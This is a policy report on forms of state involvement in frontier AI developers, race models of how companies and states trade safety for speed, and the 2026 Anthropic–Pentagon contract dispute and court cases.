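# State Involvement in AI Developers, from Customer to Owner

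## Seven ways a government can be involved in an AI developer

Governments buy from, fund, own shares in and give orders to the companies that build artificial intelligence, and in principle a government could take one over. A frontier developer is a company or agency that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Governments care about these developers because their models can matter for cyber operations, biological risk, intelligence, military planning and the economy, and because a rival state may have a developer of its own. Much of the debate about state involvement is about whether it turns a race between companies into a race between states, and whether it changes how much risk people accept for the sake of speed. The share of a company that the state owns is a poor measure of the state's involvement.

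In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, in which the government owned no stake, to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both off for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the department's letter. Ten months earlier the government had agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a holding worth roughly $10 billion, but Fortune (2025) reported that the government would get no board seat and no part in running the company.

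Everyday usage blurs the difference between taking a stake in a company and nationalizing it. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) uses "nationalize" for government stakes in private companies. President Trump distinguishes the two. He flatly rejected nationalizing frontier labs in an interview with TIME, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. But he answered "I might" on taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

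### The seven forms

- Procurement is government purchase of a product or service under contract. Anthropic, for instance, supplied Claude for government work, some of it classified, before it fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over military uses, a dispute that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts.
- A subsidy is public money or tax relief that a developer neither repays nor exchanges for ownership. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, a law meant to bring chip manufacturing to the United States, the government allocated Intel about $11 billion in grants.
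- A loan guarantee is a government's promise to repay a lender if the borrower does not. If a bank lent a developer $10 billion for a data centre under a full guarantee, the treasury would owe the bank whatever the developer failed to pay back.
- An equity stake is government ownership of part of a company's shares, with or without votes. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced a deal in 2026 that gives the US government roughly 2% of it, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.
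- A security mandate is a binding order, or a request backed by the threat of one, on who may build, see, use or release a model. The June order to Anthropic is the plainest example so far.
- Directed research is research whose goals and deadlines a government sets, though private firms or contractors may do the work. The Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for scientific discovery with AI, is a case in which most of the money is private: iXBT's *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) puts the three companies' contribution at over $1 billion, against an expected $100 million of federal money.
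- Nationalization is the transfer of both ownership and control of a company to the state, as Britain did with its coal mines in 1947.

Several of these examples come from chipmaking because that is where the US government has given grants and taken shares. The same definitions apply to AI developers, but there is less evidence of how each form works in practice with them.

### Why the forms do not make a ladder

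The seven kinds of involvement don't form a simple scale from a purchase order to seizure, because a kind that looks heavier can give the government less control. In the Intel deal, the government turned subsidies into an equity stake. It paid for its $8.9 billion of shares with $5.7 billion of grants that it had awarded but not yet paid out, plus $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a separate award programme, as The Washington Times (2025) set out. On paper, though, it had more hold over Intel as a giver of grants than it has as a part-owner. The agreement removed the claw-back and profit-sharing terms attached to Intel's earlier grants, BetaNews reported, and the government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

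"Passive" describes the legal terms of the stake, but perhaps not the whole relationship. The government also received a warrant that lets it buy another 5% of Intel at a fixed price if the company's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. Selling off the factories would therefore risk diluting the other shareholders. The government can also have influence outside the contract. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) mentions analysts who wondered whether companies eager to please the president would now order more Intel chips. Neither the warrant nor this influence comes close to giving the government a vote on what Intel does next.

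Even among equity stakes, a larger holding does not always give the government more control. The government has a golden share in U.S. Steel, a special share that lets its holder veto specified corporate decisions regardless of what fraction of the company it represents. Such a share can give the government more control than a 10% stake in Intel.

Anthropic's position in mid-2026 is even harder to place on a single scale of government involvement. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as too dangerous for the government's own use and, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out, the Commerce Department had placed it under a licensing regime as too dangerous for foreigners. The state was withdrawing as a customer while taking more control as a licensor, and a single score would hide those opposite changes.

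It also matters which government is involved. In February 2026 GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was among the other leaders, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*. Anthropic also listed the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek as investors. The US government held no stake, and in July a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed one with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Yet the US government could take Anthropic's models off the market. A government can buy shares almost anywhere that will have it, but its orders bind mainly the firms within its jurisdiction.

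### Money, decisions, losses and exit

Four questions distinguish the forms of involvement better than any ranking by strength. The answers below describe the usual case, but a contract or statute can change any of them.

| Form | What money passes? | What decisions does the state gain? | Who bears the loss if things go wrong? | How easily can either side leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The state pays a price for a product or service | Terms of use for what it buys, and some pull on what the developer builds next | Mostly the developer; the state loses what it paid in advance | Easily at the end of a contract, less so once agencies depend on the model |
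| Subsidy | The state gives grants or forgoes tax | Only the conditions written into the award | The state loses its grant, investors lose their own money | The developer can decline; the state can stop future payments but may not recover past ones |
| Loan guarantee | None at the start; the state pays the lender after a default | Conditions on the loan and on the project it finances | The state, up to the guaranteed amount | The state must usually wait until the borrower repays; the developer can refinance |
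| Equity stake | The state buys shares, or accepts them in place of other claims | Anything from none to a veto or a controlling vote | The state, in proportion to its shares, alongside other owners | The state needs a buyer; the developer needs the state's consent to buy it out |
| Security mandate | Usually none | Who may build, see, use or release a model | The developer and its customers, through lost sales and lost access | The state can withdraw the order at will; the developer must persuade officials or go to court |
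| Directed research | Public contracts or grants, sometimes the firms' own money | Goals and deadlines, often also who sees the results | Each funder, for its own share | At agreed milestones, with more difficulty if the work is secret |
| Nationalization | The state normally compensates the former owners | All of them | The state | With great difficulty: the owners have no choice, and the state must later find a buyer |

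A security mandate can give a government the most immediate control over a model while costing the treasury almost nothing. A loan guarantee can cost the treasury a great deal and give officials hardly any say over what the developer trains or releases. Tracking only public spending or only legal powers would therefore miss one of these forms of involvement.

The column on losses matters because a developer has less reason to avoid failure if it expects others to bear part of the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Such losses can fall on the public. After the US government rescued the carmaker General Motors, it sold its shares at a loss of roughly $10 billion, according to OPB. The column covers only financial losses. If a model causes a disaster, much of the harm falls on people who are neither owners nor customers, and none of the seven forms by itself requires anyone to compensate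 them.

Actual arrangements can also change from one form to another or combine several. In 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to defer loan payments from the mining company Lithium Americas in exchange for warrants on 5% of it, which made the creditor a potential shareholder. Other arrangements don't fit neatly into any form. Under a rule of January 2026, companies that want to sell certain AI chips to China must give the US government part of the proceeds, which Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* estimates at 15 to 20%. The government receives no shares, and the arrangement most resembles a security mandate with a payment attached. The payment gives the treasury a financial interest in sales that the licensing system exists to restrain. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) groups the Anthropic blacklisting and the Intel stake with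 the limits Trump imposed on defence contractors' share buybacks and chief executives' pay. Those limits don't concern AI models. They look more like a large customer using its buying power to influence decisions that a purchase contract would not normally cover.

### Two earlier schemes

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis proposed the term soft nationalization for the gradual growth of government control over private developers without a transfer of ownership. Its argument was that Washington would meet its security concerns by pulling one policy lever after another, and would turn to a full takeover only as a last resort, given the legal, political and practical obstacles. The group listed thirteen sets of levers under four headings:

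- management and governance: oversight, a role in management, and joint projects with the state;
- operations: limits on development, on customers, on uses and on computing power;
- security: rules on personnel, on research and information, on cybersecurity and on the containment of models;
- finance: shareholding, and special rules on profits and tax.

Each set runs from mild to severe measures. Oversight, for example, ranges from monitoring key metrics to placing permanent government liaisons inside the lab. Limits on development range from a duty to report milestones to a ban on training runs above some threshold.

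The list remains the most useful inventory of what officials could demand, and several of its items have since come close to happening. It is weaker on funding, because the group set out to describe control. It includes government contracts and capital injections in return for shares, but not plain grants or loan guarantees, and its tax and profit rules all take money from developers. It is therefore of little help with the case in which a government keeps a developer going after private investors would have stopped, without asking for much in return. The list also places licensing rules for a whole industry beside the appointment of one company's executives, so it does not distinguish regulating an industry from steering a firm.

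The Cairo Review essay, from June 2026, presents similar material as a chronological sequence. The first stage is visibility, through mandatory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which officials gain a say over some deployments, who may use a model, and the release of its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. The third is operational integration, which includes classified development work, military dependence on the models, priority access to chips and power, and secure facilities. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fail, or after a crisis. Four things could speed up the process: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence, or a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

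The essay's forecast is plausible as a general direction, and it is surely right that the contest is now about authority more than ownership. But the sequence of stages fits its own leading example badly. According to reports the essay cites, the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks by early June 2026, which belongs to operational integration. The order restricting access, which belongs to conditional permission, came afterwards, and visibility was still largely voluntary. The essay partly concedes this when it predicts that control will grow through improvised responses to crises. The sequence does not suit China either. In the essay's account, the Chinese state starts from strong supervision and steers private labs through procurement, computing power, standards and partnerships with state-owned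 firms all at once. Subsidies and guarantees have no stage of their own here either, and the essay treats equity as a development to watch.

### Where ordinary regulation ends

A law requiring every frontier developer to test its models and report accidents would not count as any of the seven forms, because it would give the state no financial interest in a particular company and no say in its individual decisions. Such a law may still matter more than some of the seven, since it could slow the whole field or make it safer.

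The Biden administration's 2023 executive order is a borderline case of regulation. It required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Although this is a security power, the requirement applied to a class of developers, so it is better described as regulation.

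In June 2026 the government used general law against a single firm. Export-control statutes cover transfers of sensitive technology by anyone, but the Commerce Department applied them to two named Anthropic models and to the mere use of those models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented and legally uncertain. Anthropic, which had a stake in the matter, said that it supports a government power to block unsafe deployments if officials use it through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. The order had also begun to work like a rule for other companies, though no legislature had passed one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers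 and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

Voluntary schemes are harder to classify because outsiders can rarely tell why developers take part. Another executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and invited frontier developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. The Cairo Review cites reports that several executives now believe officials expect this of them. The invitation is effectively a security mandate if a developer agrees because it fears being ordered to, but not if it agrees because it wants the government's help with testing.

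Ownership can also undermine regulation, because a government that holds shares in one developer might enforce a safety law unequally even if the law is worded the same for all of them. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, counts 41 companies in which the federal government has acquired stakes during Trump's second term. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst there, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, both as regulator and as customer, but may favour companies it has a stake in over their competitors.

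## What makes a race interstate, and how racers trade risk for speed

In a commercial race, developers compete for customers, investors and staff, and each sets its pace mainly by expected profit. In an interstate race, governments set or sustain the pace of development to avoid falling behind a rival government. Both kinds can happen at once, and they can look alike from outside because either can produce early releases and enormous data centres. But a company in a commercial race slows down once it expects its next model to earn less than it costs, while a government that fears a rival may keep the work going at a loss.

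### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the two apart. They are this report's own tests, and another writer could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

- Pace: whose goal sets the speed of development, a company's profit or a government's wish to stay ahead?
- Money: who pays when investors would stop?
- Decisions: who decides how fast to train and when to release?
- The rival's view: does a rival state treat the developer as an arm of its government?

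State money and control don't by themselves make a race interstate. A government could fund and direct a developer purely to improve its hospitals, without racing another state. An interstate race can also start over a private lab. If a foreign government mistakes the lab for a state programme and speeds up its own, the lab's home government then has a real reason to respond. The tests should therefore include the rival's view of the developer, although the developer and its own government may have little control over that view. Most real cases will give mixed answers across the tests.

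### A company that cites a foreign rival

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI Action Plan (OpenAI, 2025). The company cited competition with China as a reason to exempt it from copyright rules and US state AI bills (Meyer, 2025). It also described the Chinese lab DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and asked the government to consider banning its models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI said the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing" (quoted in MLex, 2025).

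This is the language of an interstate race, but by three of the tests, the racer still appears to be the company. OpenAI set its own pace, raised its money from investors and decided what to release. The favours it asked for would have lowered its costs or removed a competitor no matter how far behind China was. Anthropic, Google and many others also made submissions, and Just Security found that the submissions converged on help with energy and infrastructure, federal override of state AI laws, and export controls.

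It is harder to tell how the rival government sees the developers. A Chinese official who reads that the plan should ensure "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI" might well conclude that OpenAI and Washington are working together. OpenAI concluded much the same about DeepSeek and Beijing. But a company's description of a foreign lab doesn't show how either government sees the other's developers, so on this evidence the race remained commercial. It would have started to become interstate if the US government had paid for data centres that investors had refused to finance.

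### A government that backs several companies

In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They accepted safety controls and audits in four layers, but the economist Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Washington also works with several of these companies in other ways. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to the Genesis Mission, which is mostly privately funded. The companies still compete with each other for customers and researchers.

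The race is still commercial in its pace and funding. Companies also make most of the decisions, although the June order to Anthropic showed that the government can overrule a release. A foreign government may see the race differently. If Chinese planners care only about the best American model, which company trained it matters little to them, and six competing companies can look like one national effort.

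A government that backs several companies can add an interstate race without ending the commercial one, and might even speed up the commercial one. In Gan's model, if the total danger at a given research effort does not depend on the number of labs, each additional lab gives every lab more reason to hurry. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. A government that kept three national champions in business where the market would have left two could therefore raise the risk before any foreign state reacted.

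### Racing to the precipice

The tests identify the kind of race but not how much danger the racers will accept. The standard starting point for that question is the short game-theoretic model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model's "teams" could be companies or states.

A group of n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner switches on its AI, so the losers' precautions don't matter.

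A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting corners on safety helps more when μ, the upper limit on capability, is small. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. That point rarely changes who wins if capabilities range up to 10, but it can overturn any lead in capability if they range only up to 0.5.

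In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it gains this way is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. Against that, it runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

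s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. Halving the enmity makes complete safety the best choice and removes the risk. With five teams at full enmity, the risk rises to 80%. These figures are not forecasts, but the formula is useful for thinking about state involvement because it multiplies enmity by the number of teams. A government that halved the number of teams by merging companies would not make the race safer if the merger also doubled the enmity between the remaining teams.

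Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make a race riskier. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and about 42% if both know everything. A team that knows only that it is weak will take risks, but weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, a strong leader with a close rival also has reason to take risks, and its safety falls to the size of its lead divided by e, the level of enmity. With low enmity and a small μ, however, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

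The rule about the number of teams also has an exception. If teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team will win by taking big risks. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk is about 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

### Luck, secrecy and the option to wait

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of its structure for two states but let the weaker one win sometimes. A state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning against a rival with performance k′ is

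exp(m × k) / [exp(m × k) + exp(m × k′)].

Here m is "decisiveness", or how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning at m = 1 and an 88% chance at m = 10. At very high m, the model becomes the same as the 2013 one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then gives a racer a larger advantage. Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy is safer. In simulations with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open knowledge of both states' capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below roughly 6, and riskier above that. A blanket policy of secrecy or openness would therefore be wrong in some races.

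Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile competition of the 1950s as an example of secrecy doing harm. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles coming off the line like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case illustrates how a false belief about a rival can drive a race, but it can't confirm their model because they chose their examples after building it.

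Three more of the paper's changes bear on state involvement. In the first, the loser's safety also affects the outcome, so both sides take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This is closer to AI, where the second-best developer can also release a dangerous model. The second change separates two sources of enmity, an existing rivalry and the size of the prize. Two companies may be competing only for the prize, and governments can add the rivalry. The third lets states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Expected safety then rises or stays the same as the average of their estimates goes up. This change was meant to cover democracies and autocracies, but the same logic would apply to a company and a government that count different amounts of harm.

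The option to wait also changes the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version of a technology, which it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster.

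One result is that safety research can backfire. In a numerical example with low enmity, the states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Slightly above 17%, the state that is behind can hold back instead. A safety advance that lowered the risk from just above 17% to just below it would therefore make the whole race more dangerous, even though each attempt would be safer.

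In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger comes largely from close races. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is capable enough to have a chance and hostile enough to badly want to win may gamble on deploying early, because it doesn't expect to win by waiting. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits, and catching up makes the race riskier. A government that helps its own developers close a gap could therefore raise or lower the risk.

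### Where real developers differ

Real developers release one AI system after another, and several developers can make money at the same time, whereas the race models assume a single finish line. Nobody knows how much risk a given shortcut adds in advanced AI, but the models assume that everyone does. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged some of their simplifications, including that all teams are equally hostile to each other and that the race jumps straight to the final outcome, with no chance for teams to react along the way.

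Whether developers race depends partly on how they can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, pause and resume while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Both firms risk disaster whenever the better model gets ahead of what is safe. They race if that risk is low and pace themselves out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their progress until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. It becomes easier if firms count wider society's losses as well as their own. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China, but they didn't model governments.

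*Racing to the Precipice* also makes the doubtful assumption that safety only slows a developer down, and subtracts it directly from the developer's score. But customers may pay for safer products, and in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that compete on safety generally invest more in it than would be best for the industry as a whole. Competition also lowers the profits that pay for this investment. The argument that customers reward safety works best for failures they notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies have less incentive to prevent them, and that firms that spend heavily on safety may fall behind faster ones.

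Each racer in these models is a single decision-maker, which is their most important limitation for studying state involvement. A real frontier developer and its government may want different things, and they may share decisions, costs and losses unequally.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

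The hypotheses registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. In later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to choose it more often when they were behind, but that effect only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. The setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that everyone shares. It does give some reason to think that racers' beliefs about each other can matter as much as the stated odds.

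### Careful or fast: an illustration

A model's conclusions depend heavily on how it values each outcome. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) scores each state by its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and concludes that both states will cut safety to the minimum. Because that score doesn't count the harm from a disaster, the conclusion is close to an assumption. The following illustration, created for this report with invented numbers, counts both disaster and defeat as losses.

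A developer can work carefully or fast. Careful work wins with probability 0.5 and has a 2% risk of an accident. Fast work wins with probability 0.6 and has a 6% risk. If no accident happens, winning is worth 100 and a rival's win is worth L. An accident costs D. With p for the chance of winning and a for the chance of an accident, the expected value of either choice is

(1 − a) × [100p + (1 − p) × L] − a × D.

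| Who decides | Cost of an accident (D) | Value of a rival's win (L) | Careful | Fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | 50 | 0 | 48 | 53.4 | Fast |
| A state that counts more of the harm | 1,000 | 0 | 29 | −3.6 | Careful |
| The same state, afraid of defeat | 1,000 | −400 | −167 | −154 | Fast |

The firm counts an accident as a loss of only 50 because its owners can lose no more than they put in, however many outsiders the accident harms. A loan guarantee could lower that figure further by moving some of the loss to the public. When L is 0, any decision-maker switches to careful work once D passes 185. The state's D is well above that, so it works carefully as long as it considers a rival's win no worse than getting nothing.

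The state chooses to go fast once L falls below about −286, even though it still considers an accident three and a half times as bad as defeat. It does so because speed reduces the chance of defeat by 11.4 percentage points, from 49% to 37.6%, while raising the chance of an accident by only 4 points.

State involvement can therefore lower risk by making the decision-maker count more of the harm from an accident, or raise it by making defeat look worse. The net effect depends on the size of each change, and making defeat look one point worse offsets the caution gained from almost three points of added accident harm. A government that takes over the decision but values accidents and defeat as the firm did will make the same choice.

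The table assumes that the rival's behaviour stays fixed, which makes going fast look better than it would if the rival sped up too. Suppose two states with D = 1,000 and L = −400 both go fast. Each is back to an even chance of winning, but the accident risk stays at 6%. Each then expects −201, compared with −167 if both had gone carefully, so fear of defeat can leave both states worse off even by their own values.

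*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from a catastrophe is large enough relative to the advantage of winning, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is small, both race. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but race because they don't trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. A smaller advantage from winning makes a pause easier to sustain.

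The paper's conclusion that a moratorium can be rational follows from its model, which makes some generous assumptions. The model assumes that a pause removes all risk and that a state that loses the race still gets a payoff of at least zero, which excludes governments that regard defeat as worse than nothing. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

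Gan's work suggests a further limit on what a more responsible decision-maker could achieve. In an example with three labs and an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, he compared racing with a common rule on research effort. Racing labs pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the rule. They hurry because they want the prize for being first and because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. Removing the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the rule. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25%. If these proportions are roughly right, a government that counts all of the danger but still wants the prize would keep much of the incentive to race.

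## Government as customer

A government that only buys from a developer has no power over it beyond the contract, and the developer can refuse the order. In the race models, a purchase slightly increases the prize for a capable model without adding another racer. Yet the most bitter conflict so far between a state and a frontier developer began as a dispute over the terms of a sale.

### What a buyer can ask for

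A government can specify the product it buys. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security users. Safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can intervene when they detect harmful activity. On Claude Gov, the safeguards only log risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, as Judge Rita Lin explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

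A buyer can also negotiate what it may do with the product. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Work on classified networks requires more of both the government and the supplier. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. Such long vetting makes a supplier slow to replace, which gives the supplier some bargaining power too.

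An agency may also want the developer to serve it first when computing power is short. It can pay extra for this priority or, in the United States, compel it under the Defense Production Act.

The more a developer needs a buyer, the more it concedes. It loses little by refusing a small customer. An anchor customer places orders large and early enough to make a product viable before anyone else wants it. American military and space programmes were anchor customers for integrated circuits. According to the economist John Tilton's figures, the government bought the entire US output in 1962 and about 37% of it in 1968, after prices had dropped far enough to attract commercial buyers. A sole buyer, such as the US Navy for nuclear submarines, can dictate almost everything but has to keep its suppliers in business.

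The US government is a small customer of Anthropic but nearly the only buyer of Claude Gov. It can shape Claude Gov in detail and still have little influence over Anthropic's other models.

### The contracts of 2025

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year on average.

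Anthropic put its annualized revenue at over $5 billion in August 2025 and at $14 billion in February 2026. The contract was worth no more than 2% of revenue when it was new, and about 0.7% at the height of the dispute. OpenAI had annual recurring revenue of about $10 billion in June 2025, so even the full $200 million in a single year would have added only 2% to its revenue. For Google's parent company, which took in $350 billion in 2024, the sum was negligible. The exception was xAI, which expected about $500 million of revenue in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that June. A payment of $100 million would have been a fifth of that.

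The threat of cancelling such a contract gives the Pentagon little financial leverage over the three larger companies. It has much more leverage if it can also stop its other suppliers from doing business with them. Anthropic told the district court that a full ban on business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its revenue from Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a strong incentive to make that estimate large, but the government offered no evidence against it. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value.

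### From the contract to the ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services, which extended the demand to the department's other AI suppliers.

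Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude could not yet do this reliably and a mistake could be grave. It also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, because it reasoned that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address, so requiring use to be "lawful" was a weak limit.

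According to Lin's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. After the August ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He objected to the operational uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

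That is a good reason to choose another supplier. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to switch, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

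Before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. His lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to do that.

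The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letters the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two laws with similar definitions of a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Jones Walker, this led to two cases because challenges under the 2018 procurement act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, while Anthropic could challenge the two social media orders and Hegseth's use of the older defence statute before a trial judge in California.

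| | Defence statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
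| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin blocked the ban and the designation before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

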